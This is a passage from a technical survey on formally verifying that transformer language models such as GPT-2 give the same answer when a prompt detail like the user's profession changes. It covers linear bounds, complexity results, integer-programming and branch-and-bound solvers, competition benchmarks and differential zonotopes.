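The next table gives the share of top targets that passed with each method. The GPT-2 tests used only five texts for the first two layers of GPT-2 small, one for its third layer, and three for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). Each text had eight tokens.

| Model and layer | Radius | Zhang and colleagues | Interval bounds | CROWN | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
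| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 3.8% | 51.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.001 | 13.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 83.1% |

The method does far better than its rivals, but the gap between the share of cases it verifies and the share that survive an attack widens from 2.5 percentage points in the first layer of GPT-2 small to about 30 in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the discarded columns of the Jacobian, since they keep only 2.1% of the columns for GPT-2 small, compared with 6% for BERT-tiny. For GPT-2 medium they keep 1.6%, and the method verifies 41.1% of cases. That is close to the 47.9% for GPT-2 small only because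 the radius is half as large. At the same radius, the rate for GPT-2 medium is 13.5%.

In GPT-2, CROWN gives looser bounds than the interval method because it bounds each of the 64 products in an attention score separately, and the errors add up. Some of these products can cancel, as when one coordinate contributes xy and another −xy. The interval method used here keeps this cancellation because it multiplies the query and key matrices together before computing any bounds. With only a few coordinates, CROWN's better treatment of the linear part makes up for the added error, but in GPT-2 it does not.

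Computing time also rises steeply with depth and model size. Each text took about 5 seconds for the first layer of GPT-2 small, 22 seconds for the second, and 2,700 seconds for the second layer of GPT-2 medium. A more detailed account of the second-layer test on GPT-2 small lists about 220 seconds per text, including 130 for the Jacobian part, so the 22-second figure may leave out some of the work.

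The first-layer results need no sampled error term, but one set is inconsistent because more cases passed than survived an attack. This set tests whether the most-attended token keeps at least 20% of the attention. In GPT-2 small, 95.4% of cases passed at a radius of 0.001, but only 89.0% survived an attack. At 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. Either the two percentages measure different things or the method or its code contains a mistake. The first-layer results for top targets in GPT-2 do not have this problem.

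### A margin over every other token

None of these percentages concerns the model's answer. For the question about boiling water, the proof needs one margin. If the model may reply with any token, the proof for GPT-2 needs 50,256 margins, one for each competing token. Enumeration takes no more computation for all of these margins than for one, because each run computes every logit anyway, but backward linear bound methods have to bound each margin separately.

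Zhang and colleagues split the vocabulary in two. They apply the linearisation to the 20 tokens with the highest logits on the original prompt, which takes 20 backward passes through the model. For every other token c, they use the fact that its logit is the inner product of a fixed vector w(c) and the model's final vector h, so that

|z(c) at x − z(c) at x₀| ≤ ‖w(c)‖ × ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

One limit on how far h can move then covers the remaining 50,237 tokens. This limit also comes from sampling: they try 20 points in the ball and double the largest movement. On 50 texts, the results for GPT-2 small were:

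| Radius | Passed, full vocabulary | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 48 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 45 |

An estimated 45 of the 50 texts would pass at the largest radius if only the top 20 tokens counted. This figure is inferred rather than counted separately, and it assumes that the 25 texts that survived the attack but failed the full test failed only because of the other 50,237 tokens. If so, extending the claim to the whole vocabulary reduces the number of texts that pass by more than half. The safety factor also matters, since 27 texts passed when it was 1.5.

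The inequality is loose because it allows h to move straight towards every token's vector at once. In 768 dimensions, moving h in a random direction changes its inner product with a token's vector by only about 1/28 of the maximum. A verifier could get a tighter bound by using the inequality, which takes little compute, to eliminate most tokens and then computing direct margins for all that remain, rather than for a fixed 20. A full proof would need sound bounds in both steps.

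### Answers of more than one token

Under greedy decoding, a language model writes its answer one token at a time, always appending the token with the highest logit to the prompt. If a certificate shows that the first token is the same for every profession on the list, the verifier can add that token to each prompt and repeat the check for the next one. An answer of T tokens therefore needs T certificates, each showing that the chosen token has a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

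The added computation need not be large, because with causal attention the verifier can keep the bounds at earlier positions and compute new ones only for the added position. The appended token's embedding is known, but its vectors in later layers still depend on the profession.

The larger problem is that one step with too small a margin makes the whole chain fail. If each step had a 92% chance of success, the GPT-2 rate at a radius of 0.001, and the steps were independent, a chain of 20 tokens would succeed 19% of the time and one of 100 tokens 0.02% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and many tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so these figures only indicate how fast the chance can fall. After a failed step, the proof no longer establishes which token each run appended. The verifier can then split the professions into smaller groups or follow every continuation it could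 not exclude. Two possible tokens at each of 20 steps would give about a million continuations.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address the same dependence when an attacker alters the training data and the prompt stays fixed. They note that a certificate for one token is unsound if an earlier token could change. Their method trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote on each token. If the leading token is at least 2k + 1 votes ahead, no change to k training examples can alter the choice. Counting votes avoids bounds that loosen with depth, but every model must run to generate each token. In a test with preference training, they certified that eight tokens in a row would stay the same.

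A weaker property, validity, requires only that the model cannot produce a particular harmful output. This is easier to prove over a long answer because the model has to choose every token of a sentence to produce it, so ruling out one of those choices rules out the sentence. The same holds when the prompt changes. Proving that no profession gets a particular wrong reply takes one successful step, while proving that all professions get the same reply takes T steps, one for each token.

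When the model samples its tokens at random, the verifier has to check a tree of possible answers. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds such a tree for one prompt. It then uses a model checker, a program that explores every state of a system, to compute the exact probability of reaching, for example, a biased text. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or their number reaches a maximum, such as three. It groups all other tokens into a single end state.

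With three tokens per step, ten steps give 59,049 complete texts. If the retained tokens hold exactly 90% of the probability at each step, these texts account for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. The true probability of a biased text then lies between the computed value and that value plus the 65% outside the tree. The tool also starts from a single prompt, so comparing professions requires a separate tree for each.

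For long answers, exact agreement on every token is often the wrong requirement. A model that reasons before it answers may mention the user's profession in its reasoning, so the texts differ even if the conclusion is the same. A chain of certificates fails where the texts first differ, however tight the bounds are. Enumeration can instead let every run finish and compare only the conclusions. For 1,000 professions and answers of 500 tokens, enumeration takes about 7.3 × 10¹⁶ operations with the 70-billion-parameter model. That is two and a half minutes at the rate assumed earlier, although generating text one token at a time usually runs more slowly.

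## Exact verification: worst-case complexity and what solvers can do

Given enough time, an exact verifier must return either a proof or two related prompts that get different answers.

### Invariance as a satisfiability question

An exact verifier searches for a violation. It asks:

is there a pair (x, x′) in R with ans(x) ≠ ans(x′)?

For the nurse's prompt, the question is whether any profession on the list makes the margin m(x) zero or less. Computer scientists call this a satisfiability problem. The problem is satisfiable if some input meets the conditions, and that input is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise, the problem is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

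*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that solvers in the competition receive each property as a description of a counterexample and prove the property by showing that no input fits the description. The competition's standard format used to allow conditions on only one run of a network. The version described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also allows conditions on several runs.

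Anyone can confirm a violating pair by running the model twice, but an "unsatisfiable" result has no such short evidence, so the user has to trust the solver. In the 2025 competition, one set of 50 tasks, SoundnessBench, contained only false properties, with counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, found a counterexample for all 50. NeuralSAT reported that 12 of the properties held, and CORA reported that 18 did. The researchers who designed SoundnessBench also develop α,β-CROWN, and they regard such reports as likely bugs. A long-term goal of the competition is to make solvers output a proof that others can check.

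### Why ReLU networks are already hard

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every problem in NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c".

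To see how the translation works, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The term

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. One ReLU per clause is therefore enough to count the failures, and the first output of the network can be

y₁ = 1 − (number of failed clauses).

The inputs are real numbers, however, and setting every variable to one half would make all these terms zero. The second output prevents this:

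y₂ = Σᵢ (ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)).

For inputs between 0 and 1, y₂ is zero only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has one hidden layer of c + 2v units. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, and is hard for the same reason. Transformers as a class are no easier to verify, because a transformer with no layer normalisation and all its attention values set to zero is a stack of feed-forward layers.

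This is a worst-case result. The competition includes 100 networks of this size, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but in 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 tasks. PyRAT, another verifier, found a solution for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved that only 9 of the other 50 were unsatisfiable.

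### Transformers and prompts of any length

A transformer can read prompts of different lengths, which makes the general problem harder. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input, meaning that its output at the last position is 1. The results depend on the type of attention, the precision of the arithmetic and the limit on input length. Several assume hardmax attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

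| Prompt length | Attention | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Hardmax | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Hardmax | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n, written in unary | Any; hardness uses hardmax | Any computable; hardness uses exact | NP-complete |
| At most n, written in binary | Any; hardness uses hardmax | Any computable; hardness uses exact | NEXPTIME-complete |
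| Unlimited | Softmax or hardmax | Fixed number of bits, periodic position vectors | In NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Softmax or hardmax; hardness uses hardmax | Fixed number of bits, any position vectors | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer in the class. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

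These results also apply to invariance. To decide whether a transformer accepts any prompt, we can first run it on one prompt. If it accepts, the answer is yes. If it rejects, we use that prompt as the anchor, and a violating pair exists exactly when the transformer accepts some other prompt. An exact verifier for invariance over all prompts would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem.

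The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle has a set of tile types and rules about which tiles may be neighbours in a row or a column. The first row has one tile, the second has two, and so on. No algorithm can determine, for every such puzzle, whether some arrangement with any number of rows follows the rules and has the required first and last tiles.

Sälzer and colleagues write an arrangement as a sequence of tokens, row by row, and build a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the valid arrangements. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. In the third layer, separate heads find the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position. The construction relies on hardmax, which can pick out a single position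 however long the sequence is. Causal attention could not attend to later tiles, but the same checks could probably use earlier tiles instead.

### One trained model with a fixed context length

The undecidability result does not apply to a model with a fixed context length. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length prompts. Checking them all would in principle settle any question about them, but it is infeasible.

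The closest result for such a model is the one that writes the length limit in unary. Complexity theory measures running time against the size of the problem's description, and a limit of 1,000,000 takes 20 digits in binary but a million marks in unary. When the limit is in binary, a prompt of the permitted length can be exponentially longer than the limit's description, which is why the problem moves from NP to NEXPTIME. The unary measure describes the work more naturally, since a model has to process every token of its prompt.

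With fixed precision, the problem is decidable even without a limit on prompt length. A fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many values, so attention cannot distinguish all the parts of a very long prompt. Sälzer and colleagues show that some stretches can then be removed without changing the output, so if the transformer accepts any prompt, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A verifier can stop searching at that length, but even if the exponent were only 768, the dimension of GPT-2 small's vectors, the limit would be about 10²³¹ tokens.

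Real models run at fixed precision but use softmax, and Sälzer and colleagues say it is unclear whether their hardness results also hold for softmax. Even if they do, the results concern whole classes of transformers, including ones with weights designed to encode puzzles. They imply that, unless P = NP, no exact method can be fast on every transformer with a bounded prompt length, but a particular trained model with a particular list of professions could still be easy to verify. The theorems also do not apply to incomplete methods, which may answer "unknown".

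### Mixed-integer encodings

A direct way to build an exact verifier is to write the network as a set of equations and inequalities and hand them to an integer-programming solver. Binary variables represent the choices between cases. Suppose y = ReLU(x), and interval bounds show that x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. With a binary variable z, the encoding is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uz,  y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

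These constraints force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. If the bounds show that x never changes sign, the unit is linear and needs no binary variable.

With m undecided units, there are up to 2ᵐ ways to set the binary variables, and each leaves a linear problem that a solver can handle quickly. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 cases, and 50 give up to about 10¹⁵. On a 20-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 737,280 feed-forward units (12 layers × 20 tokens × 3,072 units). These units use a smooth function rather than ReLU. If they were ReLUs and the bounds left 1% of them undecided, there would be up to about 10²²¹⁹ cases.

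Many of these cases may be impossible. In a single layer with two inputs, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of ReLU states. A solver can also discard many cases at once when it finds a contradiction. Good bounds reduce the number of undecided units and help the solver find contradictions earlier.

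Attention adds products of queries and keys, which make some constraints quadratic. This slows the solver but still allows an exact encoding. Attention also adds softmax, which cannot be encoded exactly because no finite set of linear and quadratic constraints describes an exponential, even with binary variables. A solver can bound the exponential over many small intervals, but it is then solving a relaxation of the problem.

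Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, avoid exponentials by replacing softmax with sparsemax:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, τ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. Once the solver knows which scores exceed the threshold, every weight is a linear function of the scores, just as a ReLU is linear once its sign is known.

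The encoding sorts the scores to find the threshold. For n keys, it uses an n × n table of binary variables to represent the order and n more to mark which keys get a positive weight, so a single query over 10 keys needs 110. If GPT-2 small used sparsemax, its 144 heads would need 443,520 binary variables for a 20-token prompt even with causal attention, excluding those for feed-forward units.

Liao and colleagues verified a much smaller model. It had one layer, two heads and about 1,600 neurons, and it used driving data from ten time steps to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. They also removed the division from layer normalisation. Although only the data for the last time step could change, the encoding had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five samples, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds using 18 processor threads, and for one of them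 it had no answer after an hour.

Two improvements cut the average time to 223 seconds and the longest to 644. The first computes tighter intervals for the attention weights. A key's weight is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, so evaluating sparsemax once at those scores gives the exact lower limit over the score intervals. The second searches for counterexamples close to the original input before moving outwards.

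Exact results let us compare the actual robustness of two models. Liao and colleagues compared five transformers with five feed-forward networks of similar size, on 20 inputs each. Within a radius of 0.01, the feed-forward networks kept the correct label on all 100 inputs, and the transformers did so on 69.

Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task. With the simplified normalisation, the one-layer sparsemax model predicted the direction of departure correctly 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for softmax. But the certificates apply only to models trained with sparsemax. Replacing softmax with sparsemax in an existing language model would change its answers, and the proof would apply only to the altered model.

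### Branch-and-bound when the functions are curved

Branch-and-bound first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If that bound is not positive, the verifier splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and keeps splitting those whose bound is still not positive. It also tests actual inputs as it goes, to look for a counterexample.

In the earlier toy network, the margin was m = ReLU(e) − e/2 + 0.1, with e between −1 and 1, and interval bounds gave a false alarm with a lower bound of −0.4. Splitting at e = 0 removes the false alarm. When e is negative, the ReLU is zero, so m = −e/2 + 0.1. Otherwise the ReLU equals e, so m = e/2 + 0.1. The margin is at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves the property. With k undecided ReLUs, splitting all of them gives the same 2ᵏ cases as the integer program. NeuralSAT avoids some of this work with a technique from logic solvers.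 When it finds that a combination of ReLU settings is impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that are impossible for the same reason.

Transformers need a more general kind of split, because an exponential or a product is still curved after splitting. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), a later paper led by Shi, introduced GenBaB, a method for such functions. GenBaB splits the range of an intermediate value, such as the input to an exponential, and then draws new linear bounds on each part. It selects which value to split by using linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would help. It then looks up a good splitting point in a table prepared in advance, since the middle of the range is not always best. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB.

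Splitting reduces the error of a relaxation without removing it. For the earlier product qk, with q in [1, 2] and k in [−1, 1], the best upper plane was 0.5 too high at the centre. Splitting the range of k at zero gives two boxes, each with an error of 0.25 at its centre. Reducing the error to 0.01 in every box would take at least 50 boxes for this one product. An attention score in GPT-2 adds up 64 products, and splitting each once gives up to 2⁶⁴ cases, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

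If the smallest margin over the region is positive, splitting the region finely enough should eventually prove this, provided the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink. If the smallest margin is zero, the search may never end. Running time becomes a practical limit much sooner. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's tests, branch-and-bound took several minutes on a single small attention block.

A list of tokens can be split more simply. The verifier can divide the professions into two groups, build a smaller region around each, and keep dividing any group whose bound isn't positive. If a group is down to one profession, a single run of the model settles it. This method is complete for any finite list, but in the worst case it runs the model on every prompt, after wasting time on bounds for all the groups.

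Whether splitting saves time depends on how long each bound takes to compute. Suppose the bounds become positive once 1,000 professions have been split into 16 groups. The verifier has then computed 31 bounds, 15 of which failed. This is faster than running the model on every profession only if a bound takes less time than about 32 runs. Interval bounds are fast enough, but backward linear bounds at every layer of GPT-2 small are unlikely to be. Splitting is more promising when many positions vary, since one successful bound might then replace billions of runs.

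### Attention in the verification competition

VNN-COMP gives an independent view of what these solvers can do, because the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Three of its benchmarks list vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, among their network types. The table shows the best result by a sound tool:

| Benchmark and year | Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks solved |
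|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 2025 | Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| cGAN, 2025 | Convolutional networks and vision transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| cGAN, 2026 | Convolutional networks and vision transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| LinearizeNN, 2025 | Several types, including vision transformers | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |

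The ViT benchmark is the clearest test of attention. Its networks have two or three layers with three heads each, and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. They classify small images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. Each task gives a tool 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every colour value may change by up to 1/255. In 2025, α,β-CROWN completed 125 of the 200 proofs, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found a counterexample, so 75 tasks remained undecided.

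The designers had removed images for which an attack succeeded or a simple CROWN-like method easily found a proof. The 62.5% is therefore a poor guide to the share of ordinary images that a solver could certify. The result does show that branch-and-bound can prove many properties that one pass of linear bounds cannot. The 2026 competition reused the same two networks and 200 tasks.

The cGAN networks generate an image of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. The tools must prove or refute that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 tasks, proving nine properties and refuting 12. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second overall, both solved 20. The published counts combine transformers and convolutional networks, so they do not show how large a transformer the tools handled.

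These networks have up to a thousand times as many parameters as the ViT models, but only five of their inputs vary. Splitting each of the five in half gives 32 boxes, while splitting each of 3,072 inputs gives about 10⁹²⁵. This probably explains much of the difference in results. A prompt is closer to the 3,072-input case, since changing one token in GPT-2 small can vary 768 coordinates. A hull around a short list of tokens, however, has far fewer dimensions.

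None of the networks in the table processes language. The competition does have a text benchmark, safeNLP, but its proofs don't cover the transformer. Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a vector, which the designers reduce to 30 numbers. The network under test is a classifier with one hidden layer and about 4,000 parameters. For each original sentence, the designers generated variants with changed characters, words or phrasing, and drew a box around their vectors. The solver must prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647.

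For the listed variants, running the whole system would give the same assurance as a proof. The proof also covers any new sentence whose vector falls inside the box, and running Sentence-BERT on a sentence shows whether it does. The proof does not identify those sentences, and a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces.

### Programs and automata in place of the model

Another option is to verify a simpler model that does the same task. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that made the models convertible into ordinary Python programs. The variables take a few discrete values, and an attention head uses a table of matching rules to choose which position to read. The tasks included sorting, recognising balanced brackets and classifying text.

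A program of this kind suits a logic solver because it contains no exponentials or products of uncertain real numbers. A variable with ten possible values at each of 20 positions becomes 200 true-or-false variables, and each table becomes a set of clauses. The solver can then search for two inputs that differ only in the profession but get different outputs. The problem may still be NP-hard, but logic solvers can handle far larger problems than mixed-integer quadratic solvers can.

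Because the conversion preserves the function, a proof about the program is also a proof about the constrained transformer in its final, discrete form. The proof does not apply to an existing language model such as GPT-2, which was not trained under these constraints. A proof about a program trained to imitate GPT-2 would carry over to GPT-2 only if someone also proved that the two agree on every prompt in the perturbation set.

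A weighted automaton is simpler still. Its deterministic form has finitely many states, each token determines the next state, and each state gives probabilities for the next token. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extracted such automata from recurrent language models by querying them for next-token probabilities. The method does not depend on the model's internals, so in principle it also applies to transformers.

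Free pairs are easier to verify for an automaton. Suppose it has 200 states, and the profession comes before the question. Reading "nurse" leads to one state and "plumber" to another. Two copies of the automaton start from these states and read the same question, and the verifier records every pair of states they can reach together across all possible questions, which is at most 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs. If both states give the same answer in every recorded pair where a question can end, invariance holds for questions of any length.

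This result is exact, but it applies only to the automaton. Transferring it to the transformer would require proving that the two margins never differ by more than some amount η on the prompts in question. The transformer's answer would then be certain wherever the automaton's margin exceeds η in absolute value. The extraction method doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the automaton with the model only on selected inputs. Proving a value of η for every question would require bounding the whole transformer over all of them, which is the problem that using the automaton was meant to avoid.

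## Modelling both runs: doubled networks and bounds on the difference

A verifier can check an anchored pair, or a list of questions short enough to enumerate, one run at a time. To prove that a nurse and a plumber get the same answer to every question in a large set, it has to model two runs on the same question.

### Two copies of one network

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues did this with self-composition. Their tool duplicates every variable and equation of the network, adds conditions that link the two inputs, and gives the result to Marabou, an existing verifier for single networks. For the two prompts, these conditions would require the question's embeddings to be the same in both copies and set the profession to "nurse" in one and "plumber" in the other.

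Doubling the network roughly doubles the running time of methods based on bounds, including linear bounds and zonotopes. Interval bounds, for example, take about as much compute as four runs of the model instead of two, though the copies can share all activations at positions before the profession. Doubling adds much more work for exact solvers. With m undecided ReLUs per copy, the largest possible number of cases rises from 2ᵐ to 2²ᵐ, or from about a million to about a trillion when m is 20. In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) consider exact verification of several runs infeasible in practice even for small networks.

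Athavale and colleagues also tested fairness, requiring the same prediction for two people only if the network is confident about one of them. On a small network that rates credit risk, the tool proved this for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11. A network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend failed for ethnicity at confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%. The tool proved the property at 99.9%, but took almost three hours.

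### What separate bounds forget

A larger problem than the extra time is that bounds on the two copies lose track of what the copies have in common. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Interval bounds put the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. If both copies receive the same input, the difference between their outputs is 0. But subtracting one output interval from the other gives a range of −3 to 3 for the difference, because the intervals don't include the fact that the inputs were the same.

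Zonotopes do better if the two copies use the same unknowns for the same inputs. The linear parts then cancel, but each copy has its own error term for the undecided unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With the tightest error terms, the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. (Athavale and colleagues use error terms twice as large and get −1 to 1.)

A differential method computes bounds on the difference itself at every layer. Here the difference starts at zero and stays there. The next table adds a case in which x₂ may differ by up to 0.1 between the runs:

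| Method | Same input twice | x₂ differs by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| Separate zonotopes with shared unknowns | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| Differential zonotope | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| True range | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

### Carrying the difference through a layer

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced differential zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff, which compares two networks on the same input, for instance an original network and a pruned version with some weights removed. The tool keeps three zonotopes that share their unknowns: one for the values x in the first run, one for the values y in the second, and one for the difference Δ = x − y.

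For a layer that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, the new difference is

W₁x + b₁ − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

When the same network runs twice, W₁ = W₂ and b₁ = b₂, so only W₁Δ remains. The step adds no error, and the difference no longer depends on the size of x or y.

The ReLU step depends on what the bounds show about the sign of each input:

| x in the first run | y in the second run | ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) |
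|---|---|---|
| Always positive | Always positive | Δ |
| Always negative | Always negative | 0 |
| Always positive | Always negative | x |
| Undecided | Always negative | ReLU(x), with its existing bounds |
| Undecided | Always positive | Δ + ReLU(−x) |
| Undecided | Undecided | Between 0 and Δ |

Exchanging the runs gives three more cases. Only the last two rows, and the second-to-last row with the runs exchanged, need a new error term in the difference. If both signs are undecided and Δ lies between −δ and δ, the rule gives Δ/2 + (δ/2)n, where n is a new unknown between −1 and 1. This error shrinks with the difference between the runs, even if x and y vary widely.

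In the small network, let D be the change in x₂. The inputs to the two ReLUs change by D and −D. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so its output also changes by D. The second ReLU is undecided in both runs, so the rule gives −D/2 + 0.05n for the change in its output. The two changes add up to D/2 + 0.05n, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

With the extra zonotope for the difference, the analysis can need up to five times the memory of a single zonotope. Each undecided unit can add one error term in each run and a third in the difference. Each run's zonotope contains only its own terms, while the one for the difference can contain all three kinds. For one layer of GPT-2 small on 20 tokens, this could raise the earlier figure of 3.8 gigabytes to about 19.

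Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS), handwritten digits (MNIST) and particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The table compares it with α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Property | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | Outputs within a fixed distance | 150 | 121 |
| MNIST | Outputs within a fixed distance | 352 | 175 |
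| LHC | Same class when the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

On the LHC tasks that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 325. On the MNIST networks, it found 62 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 110, a difference that Teuber and colleagues attribute to the attacks built into α,β-CROWN.

### Starting from two different inputs

VeryDiff starts with Δ = 0 because both networks get the same input. In global robustness, one network gets two inputs that lie between l and u and differ by at most ε. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues extends differential zonotopes to this case in a tool called TwoSafe.

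The obvious encodings fail. If both inputs use exactly the same unknown, the zonotopes cover only equal inputs, and the proof would be unsound. If each has its own unknown, the zonotopes allow differences as large as u − l. Adding an extra unknown to the second input alone lets it leave the permitted range. TwoSafe instead writes

x = c + (r − ε/2)p + (ε/2)s,
y = c + (r − ε/2)p + (ε/2)s′,

where c is the centre of the range, r is half its width, and p, s and s′ lie between −1 and 1. The shared unknown p moves both inputs together, while s and s′ move them apart. These formulas produce exactly the permitted pairs, and Athavale and colleagues checked the proof of this with the proof assistant Isabelle.

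A branch-and-bound tool that splits the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and checks each half separately misses pairs that straddle the split, such as 0.499 and 0.501. TwoSafe splits the ranges of p, s and s′ instead, so the parts overlap slightly and together cover every pair.

The encoding is simpler when the two prompts differ only in whether a nurse or a plumber asks the question. Both runs can use the same unknowns for the question's embeddings, so Δ is zero at those positions. At the profession's position, Δ is the known vector E(nurse) − E(plumber). The difficulty begins in the first layer, where the effect of that vector depends on the question.

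### How confidence turns a difference into a proof

A bound on the difference proves that the answers agree only where one of the two margins is larger than the bound.

In Teuber and colleagues' experiments on one set of MNIST networks, differential zonotopes let VeryDiff certify about 15 times as many cases when the property was that the outputs stay close. They only slowed VeryDiff down when the property was that the two networks always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that the same pattern holds for differential bounds in general. Plain agreement requires the margin to have the same sign in both runs, so a bound that lets the margin fall even slightly cannot exclude a change of sign.

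Besides excluding inputs near the decision boundary, a confidence threshold therefore creates the gap that a bound on the difference needs. With two answers, a confidence of τ corresponds to a margin of

t = ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

If only one run has to be confident, the two runs give the same answer when their margins differ by at most t. TwoSafe can also prove a weaker property, which rules out a change of answer only when both runs are confident. Violating this property requires one margin above t and the other below −t, so proving that the margins differ by at most 2t is enough. If the margins differ by at most 2, the first property holds above a confidence of 88% and the second above 73%.

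The weaker property makes sense if somebody reviews every low-confidence answer, but it allows the nurse to get a confident Yes and the plumber a low-confidence No. The stronger property also extends more easily to a list of professions. With 50 professions, 49 proofs, each comparing one profession with the nurse, show that all 50 users get the same answer to every question on which the nurse's run is confident. Under the weaker property, the 49 proofs guarantee this only for the professions whose own runs are also confident.

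With many possible answers, confidence is harder to handle. The 2024 tool approximates softmax with an error that can reach

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

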